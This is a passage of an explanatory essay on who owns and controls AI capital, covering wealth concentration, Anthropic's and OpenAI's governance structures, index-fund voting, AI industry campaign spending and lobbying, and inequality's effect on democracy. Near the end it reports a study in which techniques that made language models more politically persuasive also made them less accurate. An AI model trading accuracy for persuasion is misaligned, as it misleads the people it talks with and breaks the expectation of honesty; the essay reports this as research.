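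The rich might choose to spend more instead. In the case where they earn 10 percent a year and everyone else's wealth grows by 4 percent, spending 60 percent of their returns would stop the rich from pulling away. For someone with $100 billion, that is $6 billion a year. With returns of 50 percent, as in the last row of the table, it is $30 billion. The money has to go to things that get used up, which might include Drago and Laine's colony on Mars. Buying land or paintings doesn't count, because the buyer still owns something valuable afterwards.

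Division among heirs can nearly stop the wealth gap from growing, at least while returns are moderate. If rich people marry each other and have two children, as everyone else does, division leaves wealth per person unchanged in the next generation. If they have three, each child gets two-thirds as much. That would barely slow a gap that grows by 4 percent a year, which multiplies the ratio of rich people's wealth to everyone else's by 3.3 over a 30-year generation. But if rich people marry people without fortunes and have three children, each child gets only a third of the rich parent's wealth, which almost exactly offsets that growth. The number of owners then triples in each generation.

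In practice, rich people often marry each other. Division would also do little to offset the faster growth in the last row of the table, where the ratio rises about 400-fold in 30 years. And each division only creates more rich people within the same families, which would do nothing for families that started without capital.

Gifts could do more, depending on who receives them. An American foundation generally has to spend 5 percent of its assets each year. If it earns 10 percent, it still grows by 5 percent, and if it earns 50 percent, the rule barely slows its growth. Foundations also don't have extravagant heirs, and Trammell expects them and charitable trusts to receive a growing part of all income. Gifts to foundations would move AI capital from a few families to a few boards of trustees, who might spend the income on millions of people. If donors gave shares directly to people who had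 none, the number of owners would rise.

Competition among companies has a less certain effect. It can replace one set of rich owners with another without broadening ownership. If it lowers prices, customers gain and everyone's returns fall, which slows the divergence. Trammell himself notes that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the profits. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who bought and sold goods carried by rail, not to the railways' owners. But many of AI's customers are companies, so some of the customers' gains would still go to shareholders.

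Some economists expect AI to raise inequality, but not indefinitely. Growiec and colleagues assume that skills are distributed most equally, physical capital less equally, and AI least equally. In their baseline, the inequality of each distribution stays constant. Overall inequality would rise as income moved from wages to physical capital, then stop rising once the move was complete. Like Trammell, they expect owners to receive nearly all income, but they don't expect a few owners to displace the others.

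They assume this constancy without deriving it, but recent American figures fit it fairly well. Between 2022 and 2025, the average wealth of all families rose 7 percent after inflation and that of the top tenth of earners rose 6 percent, according to International Business Times, so the top tenth's share of the total hardly changed. Income inequality fell slightly over the same period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). However, the record 32.5 percent of wealth held by the top 1 percent is evidence against the assumption.

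These figures can't settle the disagreement, because they come from an economy where most people still earn wages. The safer prediction is that inequality rises when income moves to capital, since this follows directly from who owns capital today. The spiral requires differences in saving or returns to last for decades without taxes, disasters or families undoing them. It could still happen quickly if returns were as high as in the last row of the table.

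### Owners outside the United States

Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even very broad ownership within the United States would leave out most people. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up growth to slow or end once machines don't need workers. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

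Natural resources would help only some countries. Owners of natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income, and in poorer countries many of them are foreign. In South Africa, foreigners own about half of the resources.

Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model, and a simple example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a country has a labor share of 10 percent, and its residents own a fifth of the capital at work there. Of every 100 units of output, residents get 10 in wages and 18 from capital, and the other 72 go abroad. The government can't easily tax that income if the owners can build their next data center elsewhere.

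A state fund that buys shares in foreign AI companies could bring some of the 72 back. If it paid the returns to everyone, the whole population would get income from AI capital and in that sense own it. But the fund would have to buy the shares before they became too expensive, and countries with few savings now are the least able to do that. The wealthy can also invest in companies that the public can't. Trammell's example is xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which was still a separate private company when he wrote. The sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in it, but an American saving through a 401(k) couldn't.

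## Who votes the shares of AI companies

Ordinary American savers can now own part of xAI, because SpaceX took it over in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. They get a small part of any profits but almost no say in what SpaceX does, because it gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before listing.

A share normally carries economic rights, which are a claim on the company's profits, and voting rights, which are a say in how the company is run. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. A company can separate the two kinds of rights, so millions of people could live on income from AI while a handful decide what the AI companies do.

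Companies usually separate voting power from ownership with dual-class stock, two or more kinds of share with different numbers of votes. Suppose insiders hold shares with ten votes each and everyone else holds shares with one. If the insiders own a fraction x of the company, their fraction of the votes is 10x / (10x + 1 − x). They cast 34 percent of the votes if they own 5 percent of the company, half if they own a little over 9 percent, and 60 percent if they own 13 percent. Non-voting stock gives its holders a claim on profits but no vote.

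A company can also give a trust or foundation the right to choose some or all of its directors. The people who run that body usually have no claim on the company's profits, and their job is to protect a stated mission. Many companies with such a mission register as public benefit corporations. This requires their directors to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, but it doesn't change who votes the shares. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so members of the public who are harmed can't enforce the duty.

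### One share with half the votes

Anthropic uses all of these devices. When it went public in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
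| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the directors the trust doesn't choose. Buyers of Class A shares therefore can't win a vote against the founders, even if they all vote the same way.

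The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The percentage of the company each founder owns depends on the total number of shares, which can be estimated from the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts the fund's shares at about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion, while *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) puts them at 6.5 percent, which implies about 13 billion. The larger total probably includes stock options and other claims that haven't yet become shares.

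The votes depend only on Class A. More than a third of the 13 billion shares are Class N, so there are perhaps 8 billion Class A shares. On these assumptions, the pledge would have the following effect:

| The seven founders together | Now | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 1.68 billion | 336 million |
| Value at $83 a share | $139 billion | $28 billion |
| Part of the profits | 10–13% | 2–2.6% |
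| Votes from the Class F share | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Votes including their Class A shares | About 60% | About 52% |

So the founders could keep control of the general vote with a claim on about one-fortieth of the profits. If they made a decision that cost Anthropic $100 billion in value, they would bear at most $2.6 billion of the loss and other holders the rest. They would therefore lose relatively little by giving up profits for the sake of safety, or by making a mistake.

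The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he isn't one of the seven who vote (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If the founders can't reach a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are split evenly, their share is divided the same way as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide.

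The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. That could take decades, and the trust's share has no end date at all. According to Dina, the founders can also confidentially name a ranked list of successors, but Lichtenberg says only the original seven count toward the minimum of three. When the Class F share disappears, its extra power passes to the Class A holders, but they won't be able to replace the board quickly. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will be up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

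### Who supervises the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so in principle those four could outvote the directors chosen by the founders and dismiss the chief executive. One of the trust's five trustee seats was vacant at the time of the offering. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms.

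Anthropic's trustees have to tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Advance notice gives her, a founder, an early chance to object to the people who will supervise her, though not a veto. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. He also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

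Outside investors lost some influence in the offering. Until then, holders of Anthropic's voting preferred shares had elected one director, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' share now decides that seat as well. Investors' power to end the trust has probably shrunk too. In June 2026, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter saw an important safeguard in a rule that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the trust, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried expected the trustees to back down before provoking investors into using it.

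That argument became weaker once the founders got half the votes. If ending the trust takes more than half of the general vote, outside investors can't do it without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can be overruled largely by the people it is supposed to supervise. If Anthropic went through the pyramid replacement that Drago and Laine describe, far fewer employees would hold Class E shares, and the founders would have fewer people to persuade.

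### Founders, foundations and ordinary companies

Mark Zuckerberg casts more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares. At Alphabet, which owns Google, each share carries ten votes, one vote or none, depending on its class, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together cast slightly more than half of the votes. Elon Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes before SpaceX took over xAI, though the merger and SpaceX's listing will have changed both figures.

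The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it has both a large economic stake (26 percent of the company) and the power to appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards.

| Company | Who gets the profits | Who chooses the board | What outside shareholders can block |
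|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly outside investors, business partners and staff | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Nothing in the general vote, unless the founders are deadlocked |
| OpenAI | The foundation (26%), investors and staff | The foundation | No appointment or removal of a director |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk, as the largest holder, and other shareholders | Musk, while he has most of the votes | Nothing that Musk can pass alone |
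| Meta | Mostly outside shareholders | Zuckerberg | Nothing that he supports in an ordinary vote |
| Alphabet | Mostly outside shareholders | Page and Brin, if they agree | Nothing that both support in an ordinary vote |

Outside shareholders can still sue, sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Refusing to buy threatens a company that needs more money for compute, but it threatens Anthropic much less for now, because Anthropic still has the cash from its share sales.

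Some big owners of AI capital have no such controller. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon each have a single class of common stock with one vote per share, and no one person holds a majority. Nvidia has been making far more profit than the model companies, so much of the present income from AI goes to a company whose shareholders could replace the board if enough of them agreed.

OpenAI's history shows that the right to choose or dismiss a company's leaders may give little power in practice. In November 2023, its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also pressed for his return. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The employees had no vote on the board, but they won because OpenAI would have been worth little without them, just as the factory owner described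 earlier could earn nothing during a strike. If AI could do their research, a similar threat would be much weaker, and whoever held the formal votes would be harder to resist.

The foundation's formal powers are clearer now than in 2023, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends company board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's normal procedure, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

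### Protecting a mission, or escaping removal

The main argument for these structures is that shareholders may push an AI company to take risks whose costs fall on other people. Suppose that releasing a model now would earn $10 billion more than releasing it after six months of safety work, but would carry a 1 percent chance of an accident causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so waiting is better for society. If shareholders could lose at most the company's $1 trillion value, their expected loss would be $10 billion, and they would gain nothing by waiting. If they also expected a government rescue, they would want to release the model at once.

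Founders who can't be outvoted can delay a product even if other shareholders object. In a letter published with the prospectus, Anthropic's founders promise to keep advertising out of Claude and say the company may move more slowly for safety's sake, even if it loses ground to competitors. They cite a model that they at first withheld from wide release because it was too good at hacking. That decision is some evidence that they will give up revenue, but they made it before the company had public shareholders, so it doesn't show that the new share structure was necessary.

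Control also doesn't protect founders from competition. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the development of AI on its own and would accept most such limits only if they applied to the whole industry. Founders whose shares protect them from investor pressure may still take the same risks as founders without that protection, because they fear losing to a rival.

The argument against this protection is that it equally shields founders who abandon the mission, judge badly or grow old in the job. Shareholders in an ordinary company can remove a chief executive, but Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, whatever they think of his plans for AI. Anthropic's founders have to contend with the trust, but a dispute between them and the trustees would be about what humanity needs, and almost nobody else would have a vote. As Vonk says, this leaves governments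 as the main source of outside oversight.

Fried and Reiter add that people appointed to guard a mission can end up damaging it. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Seven American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and later spun off its ice cream business.

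Unilever's falling market value is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company also alarmed investors in those months with a failed bid for another firm's consumer health business. The example is better evidence that guardians' power is limited when they have formal rights but don't control the business. Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI in 2023. They think its directors tried to make the company safer but instead drove out the people who cared most about safety. But Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. The only other case Fried and Reiter know of is Anthropic, and three cases are too few to tell whether guardians usually fail.

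There is more evidence on dual-class stock in general, and it suggests that investors haven't suffered. Lichtenberg reports, from data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41 percent of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

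This doesn't mean that founder control raises returns. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are desperate to buy in, so the most promising companies are the most likely to have them. Three years is also too short to reveal the main danger, that a founder does well at first but stays too long. The figures also measure only what shareholders earned, so they would be just as high if a company had made its money at the public's expense.

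### What happens to savers' votes

At companies with ordinary shares, such as Nvidia, outside shareholders could in principle decide what the company does. Most savers don't cast those votes themselves. An index fund owns shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. Savers own part of the fund, and the firm that manages it normally votes the shares. Three such firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold roughly a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company, so a few dozen specialists may cast the votes of tens of millions of people.

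Fund managers have little financial reason to examine each company closely. Suppose a manager's funds hold $10 billion of a chipmaker's shares and charge savers 0.05 percent a year. If careful voting raised the value of the shares by 1 percent, savers would gain $100 million, but the manager's fees would rise by only $50,000 a year. Rival funds holding the same shares would gain too, without doing any work. So managers tend to write general voting rules, apply them to thousands of companies and side with the board on most questions. Some now let savers choose from a short list of voting policies, but savers still usually can't decide how to vote on a particular question about AI.

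An index fund also can't sell a company's shares in protest while the company stays in the index. Large investors have campaigned against dual-class stock for years, and in 2017 the firm behind the S&P 500 stopped admitting companies that had it. The firm dropped the ban in 2023. Funds that follow the index now have to buy shares in such companies when they join, however few votes those shares carry.

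Members of a traditional pension plan have even less say, because the plan's trustees or a public official vote the shares or hire someone to do it. Trustees and officials can act on political grounds, as the seven states did when they withdrew nearly $1 billion from Unilever, but they answer to whoever appoints them and may not ask the teachers or police officers whose pensions they manage.

Savers can also lose their vote when one company owns a stake in another. Someone whose fund owns Amazon shares has an indirect claim on part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic and gets some of the profit. But the fund manager votes on Amazon's directors, and Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, so neither the saver, the manager nor Amazon has a say over Claude.

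This also weakens Trammell and Ho's argument that shares could give citizens more influence over companies than cash would. If every American received an equal number of Anthropic's Class A shares, they could share in its profits for life, but four founders could still outvote them on every decision.

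## How owners turn money into political influence

A legislature can tax an AI company, restrict its products or break it up, even if its founders can't lose a shareholder vote. Owners who want to keep their income therefore have good reason to influence the people who write and enforce laws. They can fund election campaigns and research, hire lobbyists and former officials, or buy media companies and platforms. Governments may also accommodate owners who spend nothing on politics, because they need those owners to keep investing.

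### Campaign money in 2026

In the United States, a super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*), an amount Nvidia earns in profit in under three hours at its latest rate.

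Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws on AI. It received $80.8 million in donations and spent $37.6 million on campaigns, according to filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

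Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, spent at least $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and five other Anthropic employees together gave about $2.2 million, but more came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) gave that nonprofit $40 million on condition that none of it went toward influencing elections. That condition has a limited effect, because money for a nonprofit's policy work frees its other donations for campaigns.

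The two networks told CNBC (2026) that they had raised more than $200 million by July, over twice what their super PACs' filings show. Pledges and money held by nonprofits probably account for much of the gap. These were some of their main races:

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
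| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: about $5 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
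| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher had been expected to win, received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. So the defeat of Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, didn't give the group a friendlier member of Congress.

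After that race, the industry became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her, nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

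A political committee can report a high success rate if it mostly backs candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Its success rate was 91 percent overall, but only 56 percent in the races where its money might have mattered. Its largest expenditure, $64 million, failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

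Tech companies did much better in California's legislative races. Almost all the candidates they favored won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). A committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million, and another funded mainly by two investors spent $24 million. In one primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, and promoting a more moderate Democrat. Most of this money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño had been ahead in internal polls, and she blames the spending for her defeat.

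Meta also set aside $65 million for state races across the country, starting in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Its committees had spent far less than that, only $1.9 million, when Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million, according to an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

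Research on campaigning helps to explain why money had more effect in some races than in others. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact such as mail, phone calls and canvassing had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown, so voters can learn something new from an advertisement. Owners may therefore be able to influence which Democrat or Republican wins a primary, even if they can't choose which party governs.

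### What politicians give in return

Campaign money may also work as a threat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that these groups are partly sending a signal to other politicians. If ten legislators drop their AI bills because they saw $8 million spent against Bores, the industry benefits each time without spending any more. Election results wouldn't show this effect, so they may understate what the money bought. The threat depends on legislators believing that the money can defeat them, and Brown's victory gives them less reason to believe it.

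Donations can buy politicians' time. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and their representatives. The organization told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told the attendees were donors. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

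If donations reliably bought profitable policies, a company's shares should rise when a politician it supported narrowly wins. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with companies that had donated to narrow losers, and found no such gain. This is good evidence against large, regular payoffs from ordinary corporate donations. But those donations are small and legally limited, so the finding is weaker evidence about the effect of a $25 million gift to a super PAC.

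### Lobbyists and former officials

Lobbyists present their clients' arguments to legislators and regulators, often by supplying information or draft wording that a busy office would struggle to produce itself. According to a count by the campaign group Issue One in The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, six large technology and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

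Lobbying can be very profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, yet earned an average return of over 130 percent. Suppose a law would be worth $1 billion to an industry, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130 percent.

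Opponents also lobby, and blocking a law is easier than passing one. NOTUS reports that a push to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it. A slow Congress helps Leading the Future avoid new federal rules, but the group can't override state laws unless Congress passes a federal one. Public First lobbies for regulation, so owners of AI capital partly cancel out one another's influence. They would probably cooperate more if a legislature proposed to tax all of them.

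Companies also hire former government officials. In November 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired a former Army Secretary two months after he left the Pentagon. A former White House deputy chief of staff leads a $100 million campaign for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Two former members of Congress run Public First's committees.

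People who have worked in government may know a lot about how it works, but employers also pay for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue, though they knew as much about policy as before. Officials who hope for a job in industry might also treat a future employer gently, but this is harder to measure because nobody can see how they would otherwise have decided.

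Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint posted by the American Political Science Association, argues that AI's need for compute has concentrated capital and so increased the technology sector's interest in capturing regulators. A company with billions tied up in data centers has more to lose from a hostile rule than one that can easily move its staff elsewhere. This gives companies a motive for capture but doesn't show that capture has happened. Capture is also hard to recognize because some rules can serve both the public and the companies that ask for them. A required safety test that costs $10 million, for example, may prevent accidents and also keep out small competitors.

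### Research, media and platforms

Owners can also pay others to make their arguments, which may then sound more independent. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied American companies whose charitable foundations gave money to nonprofits. After a donation, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely. The timing suggests the money had some effect, though some companies may have given to groups that already agreed with them.

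Rich donors probably influence research most through which studies go unfunded. Brookings, the think tank that published a warning by Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek about AI and democracy, takes money from corporations and says that donations don't influence its findings. Funding doesn't make research wrong, and other researchers can check a published argument whoever paid for it, but they have more trouble noticing a study that was never done because nobody funded it.

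Owning a media company gives more direct control. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied local television stations bought by the Sinclair Broadcast Group in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same areas, the Sinclair stations began to cover more national and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. Their audiences fell slightly, so the change doesn't seem to have been a response to viewer demand. Viewers can switch channels, which limits what an owner can do, but not all will notice a gradual change.

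Several big owners of AI capital also control places where people get their news. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and Musk controls X through SpaceX. For three months around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) that this greatly changed what users saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. They didn't test what would happen if an owner deliberately favored one side for years.

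### How often the rich get their way

Some political scientists have asked whose preferences match the laws that governments adopt, without tracing the individual channels of influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median and the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

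Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences predicted policy fairly well when considered alone, but that their estimated influence fell to nearly zero after accounting for affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only about 18 percent of those that one in five of them supported. So even the affluent often failed to get changes they overwhelmingly wanted.

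The best counterargument is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of policy questions. Of the 185 questions on which they disagreed, the rich won about 98 (53 percent) and the middle class about 87 (47 percent), a difference of 11 policies in two decades. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method tends to greatly underestimate the influence of the middle class.

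Gilens and Page argue that people have no real influence if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. They are right that this could be happening, but their data can't establish that it is, because the influence of two groups that nearly always agree is hard to separate statistically. Many newspapers reported the study as showing that the United States is an oligarchy, which goes well beyond the evidence.

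The high level of agreement is less reassuring for the prediction about AI, however, because Gilens and Page's affluent people had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and most such households live on salaries. If owners lived on dividends and everyone else on state payments, the two groups would have directly opposed interests in how much to tax capital. If disputes between them became common, even a small advantage for owners would matter much more.

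Wealthy people already disagree with the public about the government's role in providing jobs. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 people around Chicago with a median wealth of $7.5 million. Only 19 percent thought the government should make sure that everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68 percent of the general public. The sample is small and comes from one city, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

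### Inequality and weak democracy

Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a feedback loop in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, a summary of their *Journal of Democracy* article. AI makes human labor less valuable, so inequality rises. Richer elites gain more influence over government, corruption and populism spread, and ordinary people become more discontented. The weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality through taxes and benefits, so inequality rises further. Bell and Korinek think this could happen quickly after a shock such as mass layoffs, and might end with much larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

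The feedback loop between owners' income and their political influence can level off. Suppose AI raises the owners' share of income by 10 percentage points, and each point they gain lets them win policies that add another half a point. They then gain 5 more points, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20, twice the original increase. If each point added a full point or more, their share would keep rising until almost nothing was left for anyone else, or until something outside the loop stopped it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for a society with labor-replacing AI.

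There is decent evidence that inequality harms democracy. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025), in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, found that elected leaders were more likely to undermine democratic institutions in unequal countries, including rich and long-established democracies. The share of campaign money given by the richest 0.01 percent of American adults also rose, from at most 15 percent in the 1980s to over 40 percent in 2012, according to Bonica and colleagues in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (2013). Looser legal limits on donations explain some of that increase.

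The evidence that weaker democracy raises inequality is less convincing. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson found in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015) that countries collected more tax after becoming democratic but did not reliably become more equal. One possible reason is that much of the money often goes to the middle class or a well-connected elite. If so, losing some democracy might affect inequality less than Bell and Korinek fear, at least while most people still earn wages and don't depend on the government for their whole income.

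Bell and Korinek propose several ways to interrupt the loop, such as strengthening unions, funding campaigns with public money and restricting moves between government and industry. Strengthening unions is the least likely of these to keep working once AI replaces labor, since a union whose members have no jobs can't strike and collects few dues.

### Influence without workers

Employees can now restrain the political spending of the people they work for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). After giving half, he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely,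 2026) credits pressure from inside the company. Such pressure, like the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back in 2023, would be much weaker if AI did the employees' work, though Brockman would still have faced criticism from customers and the public.

AI also makes it cheap to write advertisements, letters to legislators and legal comments on proposed rules. If owners can pay for 90 messages and their opponents for 10, a nine-tenths fall in the cost of a message lets them pay for 900 and 100, so the owners still have nine times as many. But if people ignore everything after the first 100 messages from each side, the owners' extra 800 have no effect and the opponents can match the owners. Cheaper messages therefore help the poorer side most when the audience is already getting nearly as many as it will take in.

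The poorer side may also be able to afford persuasive AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. With extra training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The poorer side may still lack a way to reach people, whereas a company that owns a popular AI assistant or social network already reaches many people and can decide which messages those people see.

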